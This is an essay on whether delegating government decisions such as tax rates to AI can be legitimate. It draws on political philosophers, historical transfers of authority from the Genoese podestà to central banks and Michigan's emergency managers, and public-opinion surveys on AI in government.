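She might reject parliament's goals too, so Estlund has to explain why parliament's schedule would bind her. He argues that a procedure must have some tendency to get things right as well as being fair, since tossing a coin between two tax bills would also be fair. A jury trial has that tendency, and its verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken. On his account, democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified views. A more accurate AI would not displace it unless the AI were also acceptable to all of them.

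Critics have attacked this acceptability requirement, on which Estlund's argument depends. In Cato Unbound (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that the requirement comes close to a circular defence of democracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the requirement fails to block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. *Authority and Expertise* rejects such rule without using the requirement. It argues that an expert's authority over someone has to make up for that person's own unreliability, and that it can't do so if she faces much the same problems in obeying the expert. A taxpayer who can't judge tax rates may be just as bad at judging which AI to follow, though published results would help her.

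The requirement seems most persuasive where the state forces people to comply, as it certainly does with taxes. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss whether experts should choose the values built into AI systems. They think the more promising objection is that this would coerce people illegitimately, but they leave open whether an AI's values coerce its users.

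Estlund's objection applies to economists and bishops as much as to AI. It would be much weaker if people voted to delegate decisions to an AI, because the AI's claim to rule would then be based on the vote, much as a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Taxpayers who voted against the AI would not have consented as a patient does, but they would be no worse off than the losers of any other vote on tax.

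### Reasons that nobody can follow

The AI's rates might fit on one page even if nobody understands how its model produced them. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that such opacity damages legitimacy even when the government hides nothing. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people take part in decisions. He argues that a procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both.

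One of his examples is software that identifies likely tax evaders. He thinks respecting citizens as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors the software uses, not just telling them that it picks the likeliest evaders. They don't need every technical detail. By this standard, a tax schedule with five bands and a published estimate behind each one does fairly well, while one that calculates a personal rate from 400 facts about each taxpayer does badly.

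Danaher argues that even the programmers of modern systems may not understand them well enough to explain them, and that if they do, the public is back under the rule of experts. Human experts can also be opaque, since they sometimes know more than they can put into words, but he thinks algorithms are more likely to be opaque.

Danaher does not recommend dismantling these systems. He judges legitimacy by results as well as procedure, and better tax collection pays for public services, so opacity is a drawback to weigh against the gains. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, doubts that opacity is even a drawback here. He argues that it undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. But the ministers who installed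 the tax AI are subject to them, and would still owe taxpayers an explanation.

A free vote to delegate decisions to an AI would let people participate, at least at the start. It would do less to help them understand those decisions, and voters who can't tell why their rates have changed may not know when to revoke the AI's mandate.

### Equality under a ruler that is not a person

Viehoff argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that we have a duty to obey some laws because an egalitarian procedure produced them. On this view, taxpayers could have a duty to follow a tax schedule set by parliament but no duty to follow a better one set by an AI, because they had equal votes in choosing parliament.

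How much equality an AI would take away depends on its role. The philosopher Ted Lechterman described three possible futures in an article for The Conversation, republished by Interaksyon as *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026). In the first, chatbots run for office, and an elected AI would presumably have one vote, like any other member. In the second, proposed by the physicist César Hidalgo, each citizen has an AI agent that knows their preferences, and the agents negotiate laws with each other. Lechterman warns that whoever designed the algorithms would hold the real power, and that authorising the designers would probably require a vote, which would make them representatives of a kind. The third is full algocracy, where algorithms govern without people. Lechterman prefers AI that helps people deliberate.

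Of the three, algocracy is the hardest for defenders of democracy to argue against. Lechterman argues in *The Perfect Politician* that people who value democracy only for its results would have a moral obligation to hand power to an AI that reliably made better decisions. People who value democracy for social equality object to rulers who rank above everyone else. But an AI would not live among us or enjoy the privileges of power, so Lechterman doubts that this objection applies to it. If he is right, the argument from equality is a stronger objection to rule by human experts than to rule by AI.

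That holds only if nobody controls the AI. An engineer who can change the weight it gives to inequality has more say over taxes than a million voters. Equal votes on whether to keep the AI would restore much of the lost equality, as long as the engineer's changes also needed approval.

Lechterman mentions another possible objection to AI rule, that people would feel alienated from laws that did not come from them. He is unsure how much this matters, since many might accept that alienation in exchange for far less injustice. People with stealth-democracy views probably would.

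### Someone to answer for the decision

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern must justify what they use power for, how they use it and who is using it. An AI's good results would justify only what the power is used for. Lazar writes that we have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, because he is a dictator. For Lazar, the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which must be public so that people can check whether it is still in force and withdraw it.

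Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record. None of them can show that they have any authority, so the town has failed to give them any. A finance ministry that drifted into letting an AI set the rates while ministers kept signing them would have a similar problem.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that trials can verify the treatment, and that patients have reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. Governments often lack these advantages. Nobody can run the same economy twice, so the claim that the AI's schedule is measurably better depends on an estimate of what would have happened under the old one, and if the AI makes that estimate, it is evaluating its own performance.

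These standards apply to anyone who governs, though secret or complicated software makes them harder to meet. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to trace a decision through responsible people back to the voters and see that those people followed the rules, but doesn't need to understand the model. A tax AI could meet the standards if parliament appointed it by law, published its goals and named a minister to answer for it. A revocable vote therefore meets much of Lazar's demand. But he thinks a community that follows reasons it can't understand still governs itself less, like someone who lives successfully by horoscopes.

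### A vote that people can take back

Suppose that 60% of voters, after a fair campaign, choose to let the AI set income tax, and that an ordinary majority in parliament can end the arrangement. The argument from revocable consent is that people who are entitled to set their own taxes may also let someone else set them, as long as they can take the power back. Parliaments already delegate powers to central banks and regulators on these terms.

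A single vote would not give an AI a permanent right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke thought that consent matters for judging a government's continuing performance as well as for founding it. Children born after the vote would also have had no say in it. A mandate that lapsed every five years unless parliament renewed it would partly deal with this.

People might keep the power to revoke an AI's authority but be unable to use it. Rost points out that delegation works because legislatures can monitor an agent and assess its performance, whereas a vastly more capable AI would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation, which would become unconditional if nobody were qualified to resist a judgment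 deemed superintelligent.

This seems overstated for taxation. Voters can dismiss a government without winning an argument with the treasury's economists, and they would not have to prove the AI wrong to stop using it. The likelier danger is that they would come to feel they had no right to object. Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are dominated if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that capacity is never used. An AI has little such capacity if parliament can reject its rates before they take effect, but a great deal if only its manufacturer can switch it off. Rost thinks that better institutions could not solve this problem for a radically superior AI. A system that sets only income tax is an easier case, because independent statisticians can check revenue and incomes without understanding the model.

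Revoking the mandate would also require people willing and able to do the work. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that disagreement among human officials protects a liberal state against tyranny, and that algorithmic government undermines this assumption. A parliament that wanted its tax powers back would need officials who would carry out its decision even if the government preferred the AI, and treasury staff who still knew how to design a tax schedule. If the last of those staff had retired fifteen years earlier, parliament could freeze the AI's latest rates but would struggle to write new ones.

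## Historical transfers of authority to outsiders, experts and rules

Communities handed decisions to outsiders, experts and fixed rules long before AI existed, and sometimes took them back. We can learn from these cases who wanted the change, what people demanded in return and what happened when things went wrong, over much longer periods than any experiment could cover.

### The podestà: a stranger hired to govern

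In the twelfth century, cities in northern Italy began to hire a podestà, an outsider who served as military leader, judge and administrator, usually for one year. In *Building a State*, the economic historian Avner Greif explains why the rival clans of Genoa agreed to obey one.

Elected consuls had governed Genoa since about 1099, but the city depended on the ships and soldiers of two clans, the Carmadinos and the Manecianos. Its wealth came increasingly from trading privileges, such as ports, lower customs duties and legal rights, which foreign rulers granted in return for Genoa's naval support or neutrality. Greif models the peace between the clans as mutual deterrence. Each clan compares its share of the city's income with what it could expect to gain by attacking the other, which depends on its chance of winning, the cost of the fight and the value of controlling Genoa alone. Every new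 privilege makes control of the city more valuable, so the clans have to spend more on soldiers to deter each other. In the model, they may therefore leave profitable privileges unclaimed to keep the peace.

A foreign enemy makes a civil war less attractive, because the winner may not keep the city for long. When the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened Genoa in 1154, members of both clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years, and the city gained privileges across the Mediterranean. By 1164 the threat had receded and Genoa was a much richer prize. The clans went to war that year and again in 1189.

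In 1194 Emperor Henry VI demanded Genoa's help in conquering Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute and threatened to set up a rival government. The emperor's agent proposed an imperial podestà, and the consuls, most of them allies of the Manecianos, agreed. An earlier podestà, appointed in 1191, had kept order during his term, but the fighting resumed when he left. The imperial podestà died during the Sicilian campaign, and the Genoese chose his successor without asking the emperor. The emperor threatened to treat them as rebels, but they continued to choose their own podestà.

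The podestà had fewer soldiers than either clan, and Greif argues that this weakness made him acceptable. Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has 3. He can't become a dictator, because either clan could defeat him. He also doesn't gain by helping one clan conquer the other, because the winner would never pay him more than it would cost to fight a force of 3, which is less than his salary. If the Carmadinos attack, he does better to join the Manecianos, who then have 13 against 10. The Carmadinos foresee this, so they don't attack. But if the Manecianos' strength fell to 5, they and the podestà would have only 8 against the Carmadinos' 10, and he could no longer keep the peace.

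Genoa's rules were designed to keep the podestà neutral. He was chosen by a council that had members from every district and that no clan could easily control. He and his close relatives could not marry, trade, buy property or even socialise in the city, and at first he had to keep moving from one quarter to another. Major policies needed the approval of an assembly of citizens. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and he paid a fine for any breach of the rules. He then had to stay away from Genoa for several years. Other cities also hired podestàs, so a good reputation could get him his next job.

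Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3% between 1160 and 1191. Trade was expanding across northern Italy, so the podestà doesn't account for all of this growth. Pisa, by comparison, introduced a podestà in 1190 but did not keep its leading families out of the office. Its first podestà was a count who served the emperor, and by 1199 the Visconti clan, which had dominated the city before him, controlled the office. Pisa appointed outsiders only after a war between the Viscontis and the count's family in 1237.

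Genoa could have dropped the podestà system at the end of any term, but kept it until 1339. Throughout that time the clans stayed armed, fortified their houses, recruited followers and taught their sons to take revenge. The podestà kept them from fighting but gave them no reason to trust each other, and in the 200 years after 1339 the city had 39 revolts and civil wars.

If a city hired an AI instead, Genoa's rules on side business and its audit on departure would be easier to apply to the AI's supplier than to the software.

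### American city managers

In 1908 the council of Staunton, a small city in Virginia, hired a general manager to run services that its committees had been running badly. Reformers developed the idea into council-manager government, in which voters elect a council and the council hires a professional to run the city. Dayton, Ohio, became the first large city to adopt it when voters approved a new charter in the summer of 1913, a few months after a flood devastated the city. John H. Patterson, the head of the National Cash Register company, led the campaign for the charter.

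The reformers' main complaint was corruption. *Municipal Reform in Mayor Council Cities* (2003) mentions patronage, kickbacks on contracts, and boss-mayors who stayed in office for years with the support of precinct party organisations. But the reformers had interests too. The historian Samuel Hays argued in 1964 that business and professional men led municipal reform, and that it moved power away from the neighbourhoods where workers and immigrants lived.

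A council can dismiss its manager, and voters can replace the council or abolish the manager's post. Cleveland's voters adopted the council-manager system in 1921 and abandoned it ten years later. Richmond, Virginia, switched to a directly elected mayor in the 2000s but kept a professional administrator. The University of Virginia (2023) told the city's charter commission that the mayor exercises authority largely through this chief administrative officer.

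After a century of city managers, it is still hard to say whether they govern better than elected mayors. Carr (2015) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Performance of Council-Manager Government?* According to a summary in PA Times, *Is the Council-Manager Form of Government the Right Form of Government?*, the review found some evidence that cities with managers perform better, but the link remains unclear because cities differ so much and effectiveness is so hard to measure. *Government Form and Public Spending* (Coate and Knight, 2009) found that cities with mayors spend less, which may or may not be an advantage. Patronage and kickbacks also declined in cities that kept their mayors, so managers can't have been the only cause.

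The evidence on turnout is clearer. In a 2007 study of mayoral elections in 38 large American cities, the sociologist Neal Caren found that turnout was lower where a manager ran the city. People may lose interest in elections that decide less, or they may have less to complain about. Cities with managers also tend to hold nonpartisan elections on different dates from national ones, which reduces turnout whoever runs the city.

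In theory the council makes policy and the manager carries it out. PA Times notes that managers can also influence policy by choosing what to tell the council, deciding which needs to put first, and lobbying directly. An AI that only advised a council could influence policy in the same ways.

### Agencies that earned their autonomy

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) how some US federal agencies came to make policies that politicians had not asked for and then felt unable to refuse. His cases were the Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928.

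Carpenter defines an agency as autonomous when it acts on its own preferences and politicians defer to it, even though they would have preferred something else. To be autonomous, it needs preferences that differ from theirs, the capacity to carry out its plans, and a reputation among many different groups for doing something valuable that nobody else can do. The groups have to be varied because politicians can dismiss support that comes from only one party or industry.

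The Post Office began delivering mail to farms as an experiment in 1896. Farmers of every party soon wanted the service to continue, and members of Congress found it hard to refuse them. At the Department of Agriculture, the chemist Harvey Wiley fed suspected food preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "poison squad". He also built alliances with women's clubs, doctors and some food manufacturers. In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act and gave his bureau the job of enforcing it.

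The incumbents had different weaknesses. Congress had treated post office jobs as rewards for supporters, and it had no staff who could test food. The Department of the Interior had a weak reputation, partly because of land scandals. In 1905 Congress transferred the national forests from Interior to the Department of Agriculture, where the forester Gifford Pinchot had a much better reputation. The same politicians treated the two departments differently, which is good evidence for Carpenter's theory. However, Pinchot was also a friend of President Theodore Roosevelt, and it is difficult to separate the effect of an agency's reputation from that of its leader's connections.

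Politicians kept the legal power to overrule these agencies and sometimes used it. Roosevelt set up a board of scientists to review Wiley's findings after the two men disagreed about saccharin. President William Howard Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910, but the Forest Service survived.

Congress later gave the heads of some agencies legal protection against dismissal, but the Supreme Court removed much of it in June 2026. The justices ruled 6–3 that the president may fire the heads of agencies previously considered independent, according to AP's *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job* reported that its reasoning also applies to other agencies, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission. These agencies will now depend more on reputation, as the agencies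 Carpenter studied did.

On Carpenter's account, an AI would gain authority gradually, by doing small jobs so well that people would object if someone tried to take those jobs away from it. No one would have decided to replace the institution, but the change could have real public support. If every office used the same model, though, one notorious error could damage all their reputations at once.

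### Rules for officials whom nobody trusts

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement. Experts whose status is secure prefer to use their own judgement. On this view, a government agency turns to numbers because it is politically weak, and the rules need not produce better decisions than experts would.

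His main comparison is between French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and improved rivers. The French had the better economics. *The origin of cost–benefit analysis* (Jiang and Marggraf, 2021) traces the idea of weighing a public project's benefits against its costs to a French study of road improvements in 1708. In 1830 the engineer Henri Navier worked out the minimum traffic that would justify a canal. He divided the canal's annual cost by the saving on each tonne carried by canal instead of road, so a canal that cost 100,000 francs a year and saved 2 francs a tonne had to carry 50,000 tonnes a year to break even. In 1844 Jules Dupuit added a theory of how demand responds to price, which economists still use.

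Yet French administrators never made these methods their standard for choosing projects. Porter argues that the engineers didn't need them, because they had trained at elite schools, belonged to a prestigious state corps and expected others to accept their judgement. Jiang and Marggraf report that French planners still thought in terms of costs and revenue at the end of the nineteenth century.

The American engineers started from a similar position. Early in the twentieth century, according to Porter's *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, most people accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' figures on its authority alone, so the Corps had little need for standard methods. In 1936 Congress required that the benefits of federal flood control projects exceed their costs. About 1940, utility companies and railways, which stood to lose from cheap public power and better waterways,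 began to attack the Corps' figures. Rival agencies also produced calculations that favoured their own projects. In 1950 a committee of federal agencies published common rules, known as the Green Book.

The Corps's engineers wanted rules to show that they were fair, while their critics wanted rules to limit what the Corps could claim. *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the Corner House, a campaign group critical of the method, similarly notes that American technocrats were less insulated from challenge than French or British ones. But the contrast between France and the United States can't prove Porter's thesis, because the two countries differed in many other ways, including how much power their legislatures had over individual projects.

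Applying the rules still required judgement. Someone had to forecast the traffic before using Navier's formula, and an engineer would approve the canal above with a forecast of 60,000 tonnes but reject it with one of 40,000. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* describes how the Corps had to protect its reputation for impartiality while respecting the habits of Congress, whose members wanted projects for their districts. The article also criticises trust in officials, partly blaming British complacency for the "mad cow" epidemic.

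Cost-benefit analysis spread, although Congress could have repealed the requirement and the agencies could have revised their rules. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to apply it to major regulations. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) describes the method as aiming at a form of reasoning that was public but highly impersonal.

If Porter is right, governments will be most eager to use AI where people already suspect officials of favouritism. A simple scoring rule with published weights would help counter that suspicion, because a railway company's accountant could repeat the calculation and find any mistake. An AI model whose reasoning nobody can follow would be less useful, even if it was more accurate, because people who distrusted the official would have to trust the model's supplier instead.

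### Central banks

Governments usually delegate interest-rate decisions to central banks because they don't trust themselves to make them. A president facing an election will be tempted to cut rates, since cheaper borrowing can raise employment quickly while much of the inflation comes later. If companies and workers expect this, companies raise prices and workers demand higher wages in advance, and the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. When economists developed this argument in the 1970s and 1980s, they assumed that politicians knew the right rate and would still choose a lower one.

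The US Congress founded the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in 1913, after a series of financial panics. According to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026), Congress gave the Fed's governors 14-year terms and protected them from dismissal without cause so they could resist political pressure. The Fed gained real freedom to set interest rates only in 1951, when it stopped keeping the government's borrowing costs down. New Zealand made its central bank independent in 1989, and a new British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. In both countries, elected ministers kept a role in setting the inflation target.

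In 1993, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared industrialised countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without slower growth on average. But Adam Posen argued that countries whose financial industries strongly oppose inflation tend to have both independent central banks and low inflation. If so, independence may not be what lowers inflation.

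Americans have done away with independent banks before. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States lapse in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an era of "ruinous financial panics" followed, as quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026). Weak banking laws also contributed to those panics.

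President Donald Trump has put the Fed's independence under more pressure than it has faced in decades. In August 2025 he became the first president to try to fire a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed Cook to stay while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the justices voted five to four to uphold the protection against dismissal without cause and to require notice and a hearing. They did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause.

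The White House then set up a committee of three Trump officials to hear the allegations. In November, Cook declined to attend its hearing scheduled for December, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Tyler's theory of fair procedure would predict this reaction, because a hearing does little to make a process seem fair to someone who doubts that anyone will listen.

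So far the Fed has kept control of interest rates. It raised them in September under Kevin Warsh, the chairman Trump chose, and investors expect another rise in December. On 3 December Trump again called for a cut, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). Much of the Fed's protection came from other institutions and from voters. A Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee for chairman until the Justice Department dropped a criminal investigation of the previous chairman, Jerome Powell. In November voters gave Democrats control of the Senate, which must confirm any new Fed governor. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump’s reach at the Fed* called this the strongest check yet on the president's campaign for influence over the Fed.

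Congress can still undo the arrangement by ordinary law, either by deleting the protection against dismissal or by spelling out what counts as cause. Powell called Congress the Fed's "window into democratic accountability", as quoted in Mint's *The midterms give Fed more room to raise rates*.

Central banks come closest to what advocates of AI government propose. Elected politicians set the goal, experts choose the means, and most Americans told pollsters that politicians should leave the experts alone. Researchers have run an experiment on whether Americans would accept an AI that set interest rates. An AI would not want a second term or fear an investigation, so it could resist a president better than a Federal Reserve governor can. But a president who couldn't fire the AI could try to replace its supplier or change its instructions, probably with less publicity than the attempt to fire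 Cook attracted.

### Michigan's emergency managers

In March 2011 Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, signed Public Act 4, which gave much more power to the managers the state already appointed to run cities and school districts in financial trouble. They could cancel union contracts, sell public property and take over the powers of the mayor and council. The state complained that local politicians had run up debts they could not pay. Many residents blamed the loss of factories and cuts in state funding, which no local politician could have prevented.

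Michigan's emergency managers answered to state officials, and residents had no vote on them. Managers took charge of several mostly Black cities, including Detroit, Flint and Benton Harbor, and opponents compared the emergency manager law to taking away the right to vote.

Opponents collected enough signatures to force a statewide referendum. In November 2012 about 53% voted against the law, and it lapsed. The vote is unusual because people could reject expert rule directly, as voters have also done with traffic cameras. But Michigan voters rejected all six statewide proposals that day, this one by the narrowest margin, so some may have been voting no on everything. Most voters also lived in places with no emergency manager and no prospect of getting one.

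Within two months the legislature passed a similar law, Public Act 436, with some concessions. Cities could choose between a manager, mediation, bankruptcy and an agreement with the state, and a council could remove its manager by a two-thirds vote after 18 months. But the act also included spending, and Michigan's constitution doesn't allow referendums on laws that fund state institutions, so voters could not repeal it by referendum as they had the first one.

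Flint had been under emergency managers since December 2011. In April 2014, to save money while a new pipeline was being built, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River. It did not add the chemicals that prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the water. Residents complained almost at once about its colour, smell and taste. In March 2015 the city council voted seven to one to return to Detroit's water, but the manager, Jerry Ambrose, refused and called the vote "incomprehensible". Flint did not switch back until October. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and colleagues found that the share of young children in Flint with high blood lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. At least twelve people died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the area.

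A task force appointed by Snyder concluded in 2016 that the managers, rather than elected officials, had decided to use the river. It put most of the blame on the state's environmental agency, which had wrongly told the city that it did not need corrosion control. An elected council short of money might have made the same switch on the same advice. But it would probably have switched back sooner, since the actual council voted to do so seven months before the city did.

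Emergency managers achieved some of their financial aims. Detroit's manager, Kevyn Orr, took the city through bankruptcy in less than eighteen months and cut its debts by about $7 billion. That success did little for the system's reputation after Flint. Lipset's and Easton's theories predict this, because the managers had no existing public loyalty to rely on when they failed.

Emergency managers and ordinary city managers have similar training and do much the same work, but a city's own council can fire an ordinary manager. Similarly, the Genoese accepted the office of podestà but would not let the emperor choose who held it. In both cases, people objected less to the expert than to who had appointed him.

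### The cases compared

| Case | Who asked for it | Complaint about the incumbent | Checks | Could people undo it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podestà in Genoa | The emperor's agent; the clans agreed | Consuls fought for their clans | One-year term, isolation, audit, fines | Yes, every year | Fast growth in trade and relative order; collapse after 1339 |
| City managers | Business leaders and reformers, then voters | Patronage and waste | Council can dismiss the manager | Yes, and some cities did | Unclear gains in performance; lower turnout |
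| Autonomous US agencies | The agencies, with allies outside government | Patronage, lack of expertise | Congress, the president, reputation | Yes, but at a political cost | New services and regulation |
| Cost-benefit rules | Congress, critics and the Corps itself | Suspected favouritism | Others could repeat the calculation | Yes, by law or new guidelines | Rules spread, but agencies still disputed the figures |
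| Central banks | Legislatures, governments and economists | Politicians tempted to cut rates | Set goals, long but fixed terms, hearings in Congress | Yes, by ordinary law | Lower inflation, though the cause is disputed |
| Michigan's emergency managers | The governor and legislature | Debt and alleged mismanagement | State oversight; later, removal by the council | Voters repealed it; legislators restored it | Some debts cut; the Flint water crisis |

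In every case except Michigan's, a large part of the complaint was that the people in charge favoured a clan, a party, a district or themselves. These cases suggest that a reputation for neutrality may win AI more support than its supporters' usual argument that it makes fewer mistakes. They also suggest that people will want rules to protect that neutrality before they believe in it.

Six cases can't establish this, though. They are famous partly because the new authority lasted or failed spectacularly. Cities that considered a podestà and decided against it, or agencies that sought autonomy and never got it, left less for historians to study. Most of the communities also made the change during a crisis. Conditions were likely to improve somewhat afterwards whoever was in charge, so comparing before and after tends to overstate the benefit of the new authority.

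The cases also differ from AI because each authority consisted of people, or of rules that people had written and could rewrite. The podestà wanted his salary and his next job, a council could dismiss a city manager at a single meeting, and the Corps of Engineers had to defend its figures to people who could check them. With an AI, such penalties would have to fall on the people who build, buy and run it. None of the six cases shows how a community would control an authority if it could not find those people, or could no longer do without them.

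## What people say in opinion surveys

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries whether AI should take over some of the work of government, and the answers seem to conflict. In a 2021 survey, about half of the Europeans polled favoured giving seats in parliament to an AI. In a different survey in 2024, nearly four in five of the Britons polled completely rejected letting AI take decisions for politicians. The results differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions, and partly because different people answered them.

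### Seats in parliament for an AI

Two of the most favourable results come from IE University in Spain. In 2019 it asked people in seven European countries whether they would let an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country". One in four said yes, according to *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024). In 2021 it asked whether people would cut the number of members of their national parliament and give those seats to an AI, and 51% of Europeans and about 75% of respondents in China said yes.

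The two questions are too different to show a trend, even though support seems to have doubled in two years. König (2022) pointed out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence* that the second question also offered a smaller parliament, so people fed up with politicians might have agreed for that reason. Giving an AI some seats is also a smaller step than letting it run the country, since an AI with 50 seats out of 600 could easily lose every vote. The Chinese figure is even harder to interpret because members of China's National People's Congress do not win their seats in competitive elections, so respondents there had less say to lose.

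The effect of wording is easiest to see in Germany, where both IE University and König surveyed people. In IE University's 2021 survey, about 45% of Germans favoured AI members of parliament. König asked 1,115 Germans from an online panel what they thought of AI making decisions in place of politicians, and of AI standing in elections. Average support for both was very low, and only about 10% of respondents gave these uses a score of three or higher on a five-point scale.

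### Support falls as AI gains authority

König's respondents rated six uses of AI, and the more authority the AI had, the less they liked it. Only AI for routine administrative work scored above the middle of the scale. AI that helped members of parliament decide scored lower, and AI that replaced politicians scored lowest.

The same pattern appeared in Britain and Japan in November 2024, when Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed members of online panels. *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025) covers the questions about AI in parliament, and *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) covers those about administrative tasks. Respondents rated each use from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

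| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping members of parliament take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

In Britain, average support for AI was below the middle of the scale even for simple paperwork, and almost half of respondents gave the lowest score to AI that would only help members of parliament. Average support was lower for delegation to AI than for assistance from it, by 0.72 points in Britain but only 0.27 in Japan. British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps politicians but less favourable to AI that replaces them, so education seems to sharpen this distinction rather than increase acceptance of AI in general.

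Two features of the parliamentary survey may exaggerate the opposition. The last item mentioned "AI or robots", and people who would tolerate software may object to a robot in the debating chamber. The researchers also excluded anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question needed for the analysis, which reduced the British sample from 1,322 to 990. People without a firm opinion may be the easiest to persuade. But neither feature seems likely to explain why nearly four in five of the remaining Britons gave delegation the lowest possible score.

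Better AI may not raise support equally for every use. In König's data, people who were optimistic about AI in general were much more favourable to its use in administration and as an aid to politicians. The link between optimism and support was less than half as strong for AI that makes decisions in place of politicians. If the same holds over time, good experiences with AI at work or at the doctor's will raise support for an automated benefits office more than for an automated parliament.

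### Good reasons for using algorithms

Sidhu and colleagues asked about agencies rather than parliaments and found more support. They surveyed 16,911 people across Canada (in 2019) and 15 European countries (in spring 2020). They explained that a government might use an algorithm to choose whose taxes to audit or which small businesses should get a loan, and that the algorithm "would take the place of a human decision maker". Respondents then judged whether each of eight reasons for doing this was acceptable.

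A narrow majority of respondents, 55.6%, accepted at least five of the eight reasons. Most (64%) accepted reducing fraud as a reason, but only 47% accepted making decisions faster. Opinion was polarised, with 19% accepting every reason and another 19% accepting none. The share who accepted at least five ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy, though differences between countries accounted for only about 2% of the variation between individuals.

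The researchers counted "not sure" as a refusal, so these figures are conservative. But every item mentioned a benefit and no drawbacks. Someone can agree that catching fraud is a good reason to use an algorithm and still oppose one that accuses honest claimants.

Sidhu and colleagues also describe a 2019 survey, by other researchers, in which Europeans chose between two statements. In one, the speaker preferred to be judged by algorithms because they are more objective. In the other, the speaker accepted that algorithms might be objective but felt uneasy about computers making "decisions about me". The second statement was chosen by 64% and the first by 16%. These results are compatible with the support for using algorithms to catch fraud, because people who want an algorithm to find benefit cheats are probably thinking of someone else's claim, while respondents to the 2019 survey had to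 imagine being judged themselves.

Right-wing respondents were more likely to accept efficiency reasons, such as saving money, while left-wing respondents were more likely to accept fairness reasons, such as keeping officials' biases out of decisions. More than half of all respondents accepted the reason about officials' biases, which fits the historical cases in which people wanted an outsider because the incumbents had favourites.

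Survey results on age conflict. In Sidhu and colleagues' data, the oldest person would accept about 1.2 more of the eight reasons than the youngest, other things being equal. In Britain and Japan four years later, older people were generally less favourable than younger ones. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but chatbots also arrived between them, and younger people may have become more used to AI.

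### What the 58% means

In *How the World Lives with AI*, the non-profit research group Collective Intelligence Project reported that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The report summarizes seven rounds of online discussions in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

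According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% of the 1,052 people in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. These figures seem to come from two separate questions rather than a direct comparison. The share who trust their chatbot but not elected officials could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusts both.

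The figure itself also varies. Another post by the Collective Intelligence Project, apparently about the same round, put trust in chatbots at 50%.

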